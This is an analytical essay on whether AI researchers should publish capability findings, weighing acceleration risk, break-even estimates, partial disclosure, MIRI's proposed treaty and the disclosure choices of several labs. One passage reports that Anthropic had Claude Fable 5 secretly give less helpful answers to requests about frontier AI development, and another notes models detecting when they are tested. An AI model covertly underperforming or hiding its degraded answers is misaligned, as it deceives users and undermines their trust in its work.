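It helps a lot if each holder reasons carefully alone, and far more if the holders talk to each other. These figures assume that they make independent mistakes. If all fifteen have read the same essays and trust the same people, they may all make the same mistake, and a vote would not correct it.

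In AI, it matters even more why others have stayed silent. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked whether researchers should delay or withhold some findings, and observed that those who already withheld results usually did so to protect intellectual property. If nine rivals keep a training method secret, they have probably judged only that it is profitable, so a researcher can learn little about harm from their silence. The researcher should give heavy weight to the unilateralist's curse when the other holders have considered the harm and chosen silence, and to the counterfactual when they are racing to publish the same finding.

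### Whether conformity is too cautious

Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might have done badly in the past, because many celebrated advances came from people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds other dissenters, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and argues that people already face so much pressure to conform that adding a principle of conformity would mostly slow progress. It advises anyone who wants others to hold back to argue about specific harms. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones, and that science now rewards being first, so pressure to conform may no longer hold researchers back much.

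Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks the curse matters most where no later stage will catch a mistake. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects should pass it on, he argues, because later trials exist to catch such problems. He is more concerned about small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields, and new technologies, and he put future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three categories. A published training method goes straight into the next training run, and no regulator reviews that decision. Armstrong's distinction therefore favours consulting others about a major capability finding. A minor finding speeds up progress so little that the effort of consulting everyone would outweigh the harm from a mistake.

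A default rule removes the unilateralist's curse without a vote, because the individual who holds a finding no longer decides whether to publish it. According to Hobbhahn and Räuker, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made non-disclosure its default because its results might speed up AI progress. But whoever sets a default guesses, for everyone under it, whether faster progress is better or worse. Organisations are better placed than individuals to make that guess, since they can consult more people and revise the rule.

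### Arguments that keep flipping the sign

Even after consulting others, a researcher can always find one more consideration that reverses the conclusion. Faster AI progress leaves less time for alignment, but it also produces clearer warnings, which might make governments act. Government action, in turn, might lead developers to work in secret.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom outlines an argument for building a risky technology sooner, which he borrows from Eric Drexler and Häggström reproduces. Its premises are that the technology is very risky, that reducing the risk will take long preparation, that society will start preparing only once a large effort to build the technology is under way, and that an effort that starts earlier will take longer to succeed. The conclusion is that researchers should start building it immediately, because this gives society more time to prepare.

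The argument has five premises. If they are independent and each has an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent. The argument is also out of date as a reason to publish, because the large effort is already under way and governments have noticed. Many arguments that reverse whether faster progress is good or bad depend on a date or threshold that may have passed.

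It helps to treat a new consideration as a small change in credence instead of a new verdict. Suppose a researcher is 60 percent confident that faster is worse, then moves to 45 percent after an argument about warnings, 55 after one about races, and 40 after one about overhang. The likelier side has changed three times, but with a break-even of 25 percent her decision hasn't changed. If small changes do keep reversing her decision, she is close to the break-even. The expected loss from choosing wrongly is then small for a small finding, and evidence will help her more than further argument.

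A researcher can also ask whether she would accept the same argument if a competitor made it, or if it recommended the opposite of what she wants to do. Bostrom saw a moral case for never just saying whatever one thinks will have the best effect, because people who do this make it harder for anyone to learn what others believe. A researcher adds to that problem if she publishes a method to frighten governments but presents it as ordinary science.

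Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that impartial concern for everyone gives no reason to prefer any act over any other. To prefer an act for the good of everyone, he argues, a person needs grounds to expect that an idealised version of herself, able to add up every consequence, would prefer it too. He thinks nobody has such grounds. People who try to do the most good have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions, and there are probably more to come. He denies that the undiscovered ones can be assumed to cancel out, because finding one changes what a person should believe about the rest.

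Critics reply that people have to choose something, or that those who act on their best guesses do better in practice. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose doesn't create a reason for either option, and that "better in practice" already assumes a way of measuring the consequences. One critic compares the situation to chess, where a player can have a good reason to defend her king without knowing what a grandmaster would see. The comparison works only if the player's reasons tend to agree with the grandmaster's, which DiGiovanni doubts in this case.

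If he is right, his argument applies equally to publishing and withholding, so nobody can use it to defend only one of them. He accepts that honesty, compassion and other ordinary values still guide people. A researcher can also ask a narrower question than he does, such as whether an extra month would help people survive the next twenty years. Evidence about how quickly safety research is moving and how developers use the time they gain can help her answer it. She may still be clueless about the next million years, but the same is true when she chooses a career.

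### A sequence for deciding

A researcher with an unpublished capability finding could work through the following steps.

1. Estimate the expected speed-up. If a leading developer probably has the method, or another group is about to publish it, leave speed out and publish.
2. Write down how likely faster progress is to be bad, how much a year of it would cost if so, and how much it would gain if not. Work out the break-even, and use a range where a single number would be a pretence.
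3. Count any direct help to alignment from the paper itself, but not from the career it might advance.
4. Describe the finding's size, without the method, to several people who disagree about the sign. If other holders have considered the harm and kept quiet, ask why before going ahead.
5. If the whole range lies below the break-even, publish, unless news within a few months could change the decision. If it lies above, compare the expected harm with the loss to science, and look for a form of release that avoids most of both.
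6. If the range includes the break-even, wait only for evidence she can name, and set a date. If that date passes without an answer, let her other obligations decide, which for a modest finding will usually mean publishing. For a finding that might speed AI up by months, she should hand the decision to a group.

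## What each view would hold back

People who disagree about whether faster AI progress is bad can still agree on whether to publish a particular finding. The table shows what a typical holder of each of six views would do with nine unpublished findings. Race-focused people care most about the leader's margin over its rivals, and sign-uncertain people can't tell whether faster progress is better or worse. "Trusted group" means showing the finding only to selected researchers or officials. Seven of the 54 verdicts are marked "Stated" because somebody with that view has given that verdict on that kind of finding. The rest are inferences from each side's arguments.

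| Finding | Alignment pessimist | Accelerationist | Defensive accelerationist | Race-focused | Sign-uncertain | Open-science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient architecture | Withhold (stated) | Publish | Unclear | Withhold if a leader uses it | Publish if the gain is small | Publish |
| Scaling rule | Withhold | Publish | Unclear | Withhold | Consult others first | Publish |
| Proof that a capability exists, without the method | Trusted group | Publish | Publish | Trusted group | Publish (stated) | Publish, with the method |
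| Internal trend figures | Publish | Publish | Publish | Trusted group | Publish | Publish |
| Interpretability result that suggests better designs | Trusted group (stated) | Publish | Publish | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| Alignment method that also makes models more useful | Trusted group (stated) | Publish | Publish | Publish | Publish (stated) | Publish |
| Capability benchmark | Divided | Publish | Publish | Publish the test, not the scores | Publish (stated) | Publish |
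| Method for automating AI research | Withhold (stated) | Publish | Withhold | Withhold | Consult others first | Publish |
| Defensive security tool | Publish | Publish | Publish | Publish | Publish | Publish |

Most of the explicit verdicts on papers come from Christiano and from Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom comes close to giving some race-focused ones, but he raises a worry about openness in science and code rather than judging a particular paper.

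### Where the views split

The compute-saving method belongs in the first row. Pessimists would withhold it because it makes powerful AI cheaper to build, and accelerationists would publish it for the same reason. Race-focused people would ask who already uses it, because publishing narrows a leader's margin only if the leader has been keeping the method secret. They have little reason to stop a university researcher from publishing a method that nobody uses. Defensive accelerationists would have no clear answer, because the method helps decentralisation but not defence.

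How much a lab could hold back about a scaling rule depends on the rule's content. Publishing only the trend from the 2020 law would have held back almost nothing, because the trend itself attracted the investment. The 2022 correction was closer to a recipe, and DeepMind could have announced a threefold saving without explaining how to achieve it. But a rival could then have rerun the experiments cheaply, so this would have delayed others for months at most.

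People who otherwise agree are divided over whether to publish proof that a capability exists. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano argues for sharing such evidence, along with the tests themselves and any small improvements to AI agents that can't be separated from the results. He thinks a realistic improvement in people's understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. He also thinks that keeping the public ignorant could be catastrophic, so neither sharing nor withholding is a safe default.

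Pessimists have some reason to agree with Christiano. He notes that developers who wildly underestimate their models are central to Yudkowsky's own accounts of how AI goes wrong, though he expects Yudkowsky would still oppose sharing. That is why the table lists pessimists as divided on benchmarks. GPT-3 provides the better argument for holding back proof that something works, because such proof speeds up rivals far more when it surprises them than when they are already attempting the same thing.

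Only pessimists would restrict the interpretability result and the alignment method. They expect capability researchers to benefit more from both than safety researchers would, so they would share such work only within a network like the one Soares proposed. Race-focused people would publish the alignment method because a careless developer trailing in the race might adopt it. People unsure whether faster AI progress is good or bad would publish both, in line with Christiano's defence of his work on human feedback.

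The method for automating AI research has the largest effect of the nine. If it made all progress a fifth faster, it would bring a date two years away forward by four months, while a method that saves a fifth of training compute would bring it forward by 30 days before any discounts. An accelerationist would publish it to get the benefits four months sooner. A defender of open science would publish it out of worry that a company would otherwise use it in private and pull away from everyone else. Pessimists would hold it back to keep the four months for alignment, race-focused people to keep it from rivals, and defensive accelerationists because they can't steer a method that speeds up every technology at once.

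### Where most of them agree

All six views favour publishing the defensive security tool, and at least five favour publishing the trend figures or the benchmark in some form. A tool that repairs software flaws does not make models more capable, so people who disagree about whether faster progress is bad can still agree on publishing it. Even MIRI's proposed international ban would not restrict research on specific applications.

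The agreement depends on the tool being narrow. A general model that is good at finding flaws belongs with the capability findings and also poses a risk of misuse.

Competitors can learn something from trend figures. But a rival who learns that a company's models are improving quickly still has to find out how, while a government can act on that information directly. Only race-focused people would hold the figures back, because a close rival may cut corners if it learns how close it is. They would show the figures to regulators instead.

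### Between publishing and silence

Several partial forms of publication lie between the paper and the drawer, and each suits some findings much better than others.

**Delaying publication**, the standard remedy in computer security, suits a security tool that reveals the flaws it repairs. Delay also does more to slow AI progress when a finding automates research than when it saves compute once, because delaying a one-off saving doesn't change when distant milestones arrive. If an automation method makes progress a fifth faster and its discoverer publishes it six months late, every later milestone arrives one month later than it would have without the delay, provided nobody else finds the method in the meantime.

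**Publishing the result without the method** works well for showing that a capability exists. In August 2023 Christiano's evaluation project, ARC Evals, described some of its tests of GPT-4 and Claude. It left out the transcripts, the details of the agents it had built and any detailed account of their strengths and weaknesses. Christiano thought it should eventually share much more, but the partial version still gave the public a warning. This approach works badly for a surprising result, because the news alone speeds up rivals.

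**Publishing only the trend** suits a company's internal figures, and suits steady efficiency improvements even better, because regulators need to know how fast these happen. MIRI's proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and leave runs below 10²² unmonitored. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, then in just over four years an unmonitored run could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ operations today. A regulator that knows the rate can adjust the limits without knowing the methods.

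**Sharing with a trusted group** suits interpretability results, which are most useful to a few hundred people, and findings so important that one person shouldn't decide alone whether to publish them. But researchers currently have nobody to share them with. MIRI's agreement would require every member state to set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, similar to American procedures for nuclear secrets. A government could build such a channel without adopting the rest of the agreement, and it would give the researcher with the compute-saving method a place to report it.

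### Asking alignment researchers to stop publishing

Some alignment researchers think their colleagues should stop publishing ideas about AI altogether. One argued in a forum post that far more people, with far more money, are trying to build superintelligence than to align it, and that a few careless changes can make an aligned design dangerous. The writer therefore tells colleagues to publish only what helps alignment more than capabilities, and expects almost nothing to pass that test. The writer would hold back an idea that fails it even if the effect is small, because many small effects add up. The same applies if the idea is already public, because drawing attention to it spreads it further, as happened with Baidu's scaling curves.

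This rule is stricter than the ratio test, which in the earlier example required ten hours of direct help to alignment for each day of general speed-up. Under the writer's rule, alignment has to gain the whole day, which takes 16 hours of direct help. The extra six hours are needed because the rule gives no weight to the benefits of early AI.

The main objection to withholding ideas is that it would hurt alignment research much more than capabilities research. Critics argue that ideas that improve AI are hard to find and that busy capability researchers ignore most ideas until they see strong evidence, so an alignment researcher's speculation rarely speeds anyone up. But a researcher who is afraid to say something dangerous may also become afraid to think about it, and alignment researchers need to understand how others expect to reach general AI. One critic would still think twice about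 publishing a cheap training trick that the researcher had tested and found to work. That line seems about right, because testing turns an idea into a capability finding.

The writer accepts that alignment would be harder without open publication but considers the present situation worse. The post is weakest on what should replace publication. The writer admits there is no infrastructure for sharing research privately and advises people to keep their ideas to themselves.

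Withholding findings has worked at least once. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, began in 1940 to withhold papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One contained a measurement showing that graphite would be excellent for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it.

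The example is encouraging, but it concerns a single number that the rival had measured badly and had no reason to measure again. A developer who tries a new training method quickly finds out whether it works, and several other developers are trying similar methods. The physicists also knew whom they wanted to keep the measurement from, whereas an alignment researcher who doesn't publish an idea also keeps it from other alignment researchers.

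### Legal limits on publishing

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to forbid some publication. The website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, carries *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, written by MIRI's technical governance team. In November 2025 the team released a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The following May, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) promoted the agreement and repeated the warning that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe.

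Both versions would bar states from sharing prohibited research or letting anyone under their jurisdiction carry it out. Sharing includes publishing, teaching, funding and hosting. The restricted categories include better training methods, ways of training across scattered computers that inspectors couldn't monitor, and better AI chips. An international body would sort restricted research into work that may continue under monitoring and work that must stop. The November version explicitly permits research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling.

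The website draft clearly restricts the compute-saving method, because it covers any improvement in training methods that makes models more capable or AI development more efficient. The November text restricts methods that would "dramatically reduce" the computing resources needed, and a saving of a fifth is hardly dramatic. But the November commentary says the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. So the researcher could not tell from the November document whether she may publish. The international body would decide, and it could change the boundary later.

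The website draft's definition of training methods also excludes techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. The draft might therefore not cover a way of prompting existing models to do AI research, even though that could speed up progress more than any single training method.

Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as compute because they think limits on compute alone would fail. If developers can't use more compute, they can build more capable models only by finding better methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithms alone improve about threefold a year, so the compute-saving method would be worth about 74 days of progress instead of 30. They also fear another invention like the Transformer, which they estimate brought about two years of algorithmic progress with little warning.

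Each state would have to penalise violations heavily enough to deter them. The website draft suggests the American law on nuclear secrets as a possible template. Under that law, sharing such secrets with treasonous intent could carry the death penalty. The November version cites the same law for its fines and imprisonment, but says the precedent may not apply directly. Interviews with researchers, checks on where they work and auditors inside high-risk organisations would help detect violations, and whistleblowers could receive asylum. Members would first use diplomatic pressure and sanctions against a state that broke the rules. The website draft allows cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities as a last resort.

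One serious objection is that nobody could enforce a ban on research. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Aaron Scher of the same team, developers needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide to produce around half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. The group that rebuilt Moonshot's method from its paper also used eight chips.

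Scher replies that small tests often mislead, so researchers who want to advance the frontier need bigger and more visible experiments. He also expects that making the research a crime would cut effort on it to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

A ban on publishing is much easier to enforce than a ban on research, because a paper has to be findable to count as published. Inspectors could monitor open research as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear science. The drafts suggest that governments could start with publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. A publishing ban would slow the spread of methods between developers, but it would do little to stop a large company from discovering them and using them in private.

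In the United States, courts might strike down the law. Mark and Scher think the constitutional right to free speech probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not the parameters of a finished model. A researcher may therefore have a stronger right to publish a training method than a company has to release a model trained with it. Courts presume that a government order forbidding publication in advance, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional unless the speech threatens harm that is "direct, immediate, and irreparable".

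The government met that test once, in 1979, when a district court stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how to make a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published much of the same information, so no higher court ruled on it. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative danger, even an existential one.

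When they wrote in 2025, no AI had caused destruction that a government could point to. A government could now cite the attacks by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but it would still have to connect future harm to a particular paper. A 1 in 6,500 chance of catastrophe, as in the earlier example, is neither direct nor immediate, however large the expected harm.

Mark and Scher still think classification is sound policy, and suggest that lawmakers write the justification for such restraints into the law. Another option is to regulate how developers use a method instead of what researchers write about it. Under the November agreement, inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. If developers may not use an unapproved method, publishing it speeds them up much less. Courts have often upheld rules on what software does, even when the software also expresses ideas.

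A law that classified AI research might also serve a different purpose. Mark and Scher point out that governments may want to keep valuable methods from foreign rivals. A country that classified its best methods but let its own companies keep using them would protect its lead without slowing the frontier. Race-focused people and pessimists could therefore support the same bill while hoping for different results, and the pessimists might not get the slowdown they wanted.

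### Publishing everything

Accelerationists would publish all nine findings because they want faster progress. Defenders of open science would also publish all nine, so that others can check the work. They have the better argument for a rule without exceptions, because such a rule doesn't require an official, editor or company to decide what is too dangerous. Christiano says scientists have a strong presumption that more accurate information reduces risk, and he thinks it is right unless somebody has a strong argument against it.

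The main objection is that the nine findings differ too much for one rule to cover them all. Wrongly publishing a method that saves a fifth of compute brings AI progress forward by a few days, but wrongly publishing one that makes all research a fifth faster may bring it forward by months.

Defenders of open science reply that a company allowed to withhold hazardous findings will label its most valuable findings hazardous. Like the objection about power, this reply is persuasive mainly when the company keeps using the findings it withholds.

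Such a company can remedy this without publishing everything by disclosing its progress and naming in advance the one kind of finding it will withhold, such as methods that speed up research itself. Outsiders can then check each decision against that description, which they could not do with a general exception for hazardous findings.

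## How AI developers have used this reason, and how such decisions go wrong

MIRI and Anthropic have both kept research private and cited the speed of AI progress as a reason. In November 2026, OpenAI cited the same reason for publishing confidential figures, hoping the industry would agree to slow down. Outsiders can see little of what these decisions achieved, but they can see some of the ways such decisions go wrong.

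### MIRI and Google DeepMind

In 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results stayed inside the organisation unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. In the announcement, MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares gave the danger of speeding up AI as one of several reasons. MIRI was also in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time. He thought outsiders would get little from such ideas anyway.

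MIRI was looking for basic concepts that would let people think clearly about alignment, and Soares couldn't predict what else those concepts would make possible. He said they might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates an upper and a lower bound for every result. It makes calculations more reliable but not faster, so MIRI could safely share a similar theory of alignment with everyone. Or they might resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though people can build a program that recognises cats without thinking much about probability. In that case, publishing them might help developers build more powerful AI, so Soares called for caution and possibly very long delays.

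He admitted that this danger shrinks if powerful AI is close, because a basic idea then has too little time to turn into a better training method. In 2018, MIRI was too unsure when powerful AI would arrive to rely on that. Someone who now expects dangerous AI within a few years has a better reason to publish theory. This argument doesn't apply to the compute-saving method, since developers could use it in their next training run.

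Soares also gave a psychological reason for MIRI's secrecy. Its researchers reported that they shied away from ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet worked out. Their brainstorming went further when they met in closed rooms, knowing that nothing would leave without a lengthy review. Secrecy apparently helped them think, rather than inhibiting them as critics fear, because they could check an idea's safety after having it. The evidence is self-reports from a few people who favoured the policy.

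Soares expected MIRI's policy of keeping research private to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get feedback, but he still expected the research to go faster overall. Nobody outside MIRI can tell whether it did, because MIRI kept the research private. In 2023, a forum essay called *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* reported that the policy was still in force and that MIRI's staff were guarded even with other alignment researchers. It quotes a person who had helped to keep the secrets and later thought the secrecy had been excessive. That person had feared that Soares's and Yudkowsky's way of thinking would spread through the alignment community to OpenAI and speed up its work, but "we didn't have enough evidence to believe this".

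There is less evidence about Google DeepMind. Wasil and colleagues report that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested in a 2023 interview that the AI industry's culture of open publication may need to end. His reason was the need for care with very powerful technologies in general, which covers misuse as well as speed. Soares credited DeepMind with promoting its work less than it could have after about 2016, including AlphaStar, a system that played a strategy game. He thought this was probably deliberate. Reducing hype can lower the investment a finding attracts without hiding the finding. But Soares was guessing at DeepMind's motive, and a company may also keep quiet because it has nothing to sell yet.

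### Anthropic's papers and products

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes models better at any sort of task, "alignment capabilities" research trains them to be more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science" tests whether they really are. The company wrote that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This category includes work on making language models more efficient, so Anthropic would probably have kept the compute-saving method private.

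A rule based on categories is quick to apply because nobody has to estimate how many days a paper would speed up AI progress. But it also misclassifies some findings. Anthropic counts training from human feedback as safety research, though it may have sped up AI more than most capability papers. Somebody using the ratio test would have to compare its safety benefit with that speedup.

The 2023 statement also covered products. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began to release Claude about a year later, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This is close to holding back a finding until another group is near the same result, which is the way of holding back that gives up the least. But the gap had not closed. One reader, commenting under *Anthropic's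 Core Views on AI Safety*, thought the release had advanced what the public could use, and feared that Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up AI by racing each other.

Anthropic has since become much less reluctant to release models that lead the field. Fortune (2026) reports that when the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote that it outperformed nearly every other public model he had used "by a considerable margin". Rather than hold the model back, Anthropic tried to limit its effect on AI progress by training or equipping it to detect requests for help developing frontier language models and to respond less helpfully, without telling the user. The company's justification was the danger of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. According to Willison (2026), a programmer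 who writes about AI tools, Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

AI researchers were furious. A critic quoted by Fortune complained that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific and technological progress. The restriction was meant to slow AI research, so he and Anthropic agreed about that effect but disagreed about whether it was good. Willison's objection to a model that silently corrupts its replies is harder to answer, because a scientist who gets a bad answer can't tell whether the model failed or the safeguards degraded the answer. Within days, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible, though Willison would have preferred it to drop them.

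In November 2026, Anthropic was still using the reason it gave in 2023 for keeping methods private. METR spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, and found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic removed parts of METR's report before publication. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up was commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check.

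His reason justifies hiding the methods. It is a weaker reason for hiding the size of the speed-up, but METR said the removals also limited how it could report its more detailed estimates of that. Anthropic may have feared that the estimates would reveal which methods mattered, but readers can't tell whether this was why.

### OpenAI's decision to publish

Later the same month, OpenAI released the kind of figure that Anthropic may have removed, when Jakub Pachocki published the log-perplexity scores described earlier.

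A log-perplexity score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, e^(−score) gives a typical value of p. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* adds two more points from Pachocki's post, so five levels can be compared.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI saw, or expects |
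|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | New abilities that nobody can name yet |

Small changes in the score came with very large changes in ability. Pachocki acknowledged that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. He expects AI systems to help find a wave of fundamental improvements in pre-training, perhaps as early as 2027. He also expects today's methods of checking alignment to work less well as models get better at noticing when they are being tested.

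He published the figures because he wants developers to agree on limits. They would commit not to pass a given level, judged by perplexity and other measures, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

Pachocki admitted that the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands, but competitors may learn more than that. Mowshowitz notes that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI attributes the improvement mainly to its long-term investment in research and compute. A rival that had concluded that pre-training could bring little further improvement now has evidence to the contrary. GPT-3 sped up OpenAI's rivals in much the same way, by showing that an expensive approach worked.

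For someone who thinks faster progress is harmful, the release is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of limits enough to outweigh the speed-up. Suppose the figures bring the frontier forward by two days, and a common limit would delay it by 90. Publishing them is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of such a limit by more than about 2 percentage points. If rivals respond strongly and the frontier moves forward by two weeks, publishing would have to raise that chance by more than about 16 points.

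Some people who favour slowing down welcomed the release. Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped that other companies would follow, because perplexity is a natural measure to set limits on. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute, since more efficient methods seem to account for much of the recent acceleration. A method that saves a fifth of the compute would let a developer train a better model without exceeding a compute limit, but a perplexity limit would account for the improvement.

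Others doubted that the measure could support a limit. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out, and Pachocki concedes, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Developers could therefore set a limit at 0.70 without knowing whether the danger starts at 0.72.

A bigger problem is that the score misses some gains in capability. Mint's *Explained* lists weaknesses that Pachocki himself named, including that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's score, OpenAI could still have made nearly all its progress up to GPT-5.2, because that progress came from other stages of training. A limit would need a second measure for those stages, and Pachocki's phrase "other measurements"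 doesn't specify one.

Nobody knows the lowest score that any model could reach, either. If that score is 0.3, going from 0.91 to 0.80 removed less than a fifth of the avoidable error, but if it is 0.6, the change removed more than a third. So rivals can't tell exactly how large OpenAI's gain was, and regulators can't tell how much further scores could fall.

Pachocki set no first limit or date, and Hindustan Times reported that other laboratories' scores were not available. Competitors got the information immediately, but the benefit depends on what other companies do. OpenAI would also benefit from a common limit if it were ahead, since its rivals would have to stop at the same point. Still, publishing figures that companies normally keep secret is better evidence of a wish to slow down than withholding them, which a profit-seeking company would have done anyway.

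### Secrecy that also pays

McCandlish gave a commercial reason and a safety reason for the removals from METR's report. He deserves credit for naming both, but when both reasons favor withholding information, outsiders can't tell which one led to the decision. They also can't tell which reason led to the silent limits on Fable 5, which hindered the people most likely to build a competing model.

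In a few cases, a company's choices can suggest whether it is worried about speeding up AI progress or about losing money. A report that an expensive idea failed speeds up other laboratories but has little value as a product, so a company worried about speed would be more careful with it than one worried about money. A company can also show a method confidentially to outside alignment researchers who have promised not to build models, which would speed up progress very little. If it refuses even that, its concern is probably commercial.

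When a company has mixed motives, its stated concern about speed is weak evidence that the decision was right. The decision could still be right, since a leading company might use its larger lead for safety.

### Products and internal models that move faster than papers

A company can keep every paper private and still speed up the field through its products. Christiano guesses that the release of ChatGPT sped up the field about as much as two to seven papers like the one in the dilemma. Chinese developers also seem to gain far more from the answers of American models than from published research. Anthropic's policy on papers therefore blocks only the smaller of these two ways of speeding up the field.

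The company's defence, a serious one, is that many safety methods only work on large models and that selling those models pays for the research. This might justify the products, but it doesn't make the papers more important than them.

Holding a model back doesn't keep it from speeding up AI progress if the company uses it to build the next one. According to HeadTopics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers*, METR found that Anthropic had finished training three models since the summer that it hadn't released. Staff using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. People are bad at judging their own productivity, and METR warned that it might be overstating the acceleration, but it thought AI was responsible for most of the speedup. If Anthropic made two years' progress in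 one, a method worth 30 days of progress is a small part of what the company adds to the pace of AI, whether or not it publishes the method.

### Safety researchers who withdraw

The 2023 essay that described MIRI's secrecy was mainly an attack on "individual withdrawal", its writer's term for when people who worry about AI refuse jobs at AI companies, avoid research that might help capabilities, or don't publish their alignment work. Governments can slow everyone, and companies can agree to slow down together, but withdrawal removes only the people who worry. The writer argued that this leaves AI companies with fewer cautious staff, makes alignment research worse, and weakens the case for a government pause, because politicians listen to warnings from people who built the technology.

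A rough calculation supports the complaint. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 500 people work on alignment and 20,000 on capabilities. One person's work for a year then brings alignment forward by about 17.5 hours, or capabilities by about 26 minutes. If an alignment researcher gets half as much done because she can't discuss her ideas, alignment loses almost nine hours a year. Under the ratio test used earlier, her silence is worthwhile only if sharing her work would have brought dangerous AI forward by more than 21 hours a year, nearly fifty times the average capability researcher's contribution.

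This is a reason to keep publishing ordinary alignment work, but not everything, because a rare finding can matter much more than the average one. One commenter proposed a sensible exception. If anybody building general AI would have to discover an idea, an alignment researcher can keep it private until somebody else publishes it, and then work on it openly. The downside is that outside alignment researchers don't get a head start on the idea. The commenter decides case by case, finds it stressful, and never learns whether the decisions were right, but thinks blanket policies are worse.

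The writer wanted people to go further and stop worrying about speeding up AI, asking only what makes AI safer. As commenters replied, this is a mistake if having more time for alignment makes AI safer. The writer argues more convincingly that people tend to feel more responsible for harm they cause by acting than for harm they cause by staying out. They may therefore believe a weak argument that a paper speeds up AI while dismissing an equally weak argument that it helps make AI safer.

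### Small findings treated as decisive

MIRI's work on logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, is the clearest example of a small finding treated with great caution. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, recalled that the group "tried paranoidly" to make sure it wasn't dangerous before releasing it, although it involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers had no use for it.

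He described ideas close to alignment as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless". Nobody can prove that an idea will never help anyone advance capabilities, so a researcher who applies this standard has to keep nearly everything secret. It helps to write down each step by which the idea would reach a frontier model.

MIRI's fear about OpenAI involves four steps: an outside researcher picks up the way of thinking, takes it to OpenAI, persuades colleagues there, and helps them find a better training method. If each step has a one in five chance, the whole sequence has a 1 in 625 chance. Even if the resulting method doubled the efficiency of frontier training, saving about 93 days, the expected speed-up would be under four hours. Someone who thinks each day of speed-up is very dangerous might still decide that those four hours outweigh a paper's benefits, but would then have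 to explain why they don't apply the same standard to a company's products or to their own conversations.

### Decisions that nobody can check

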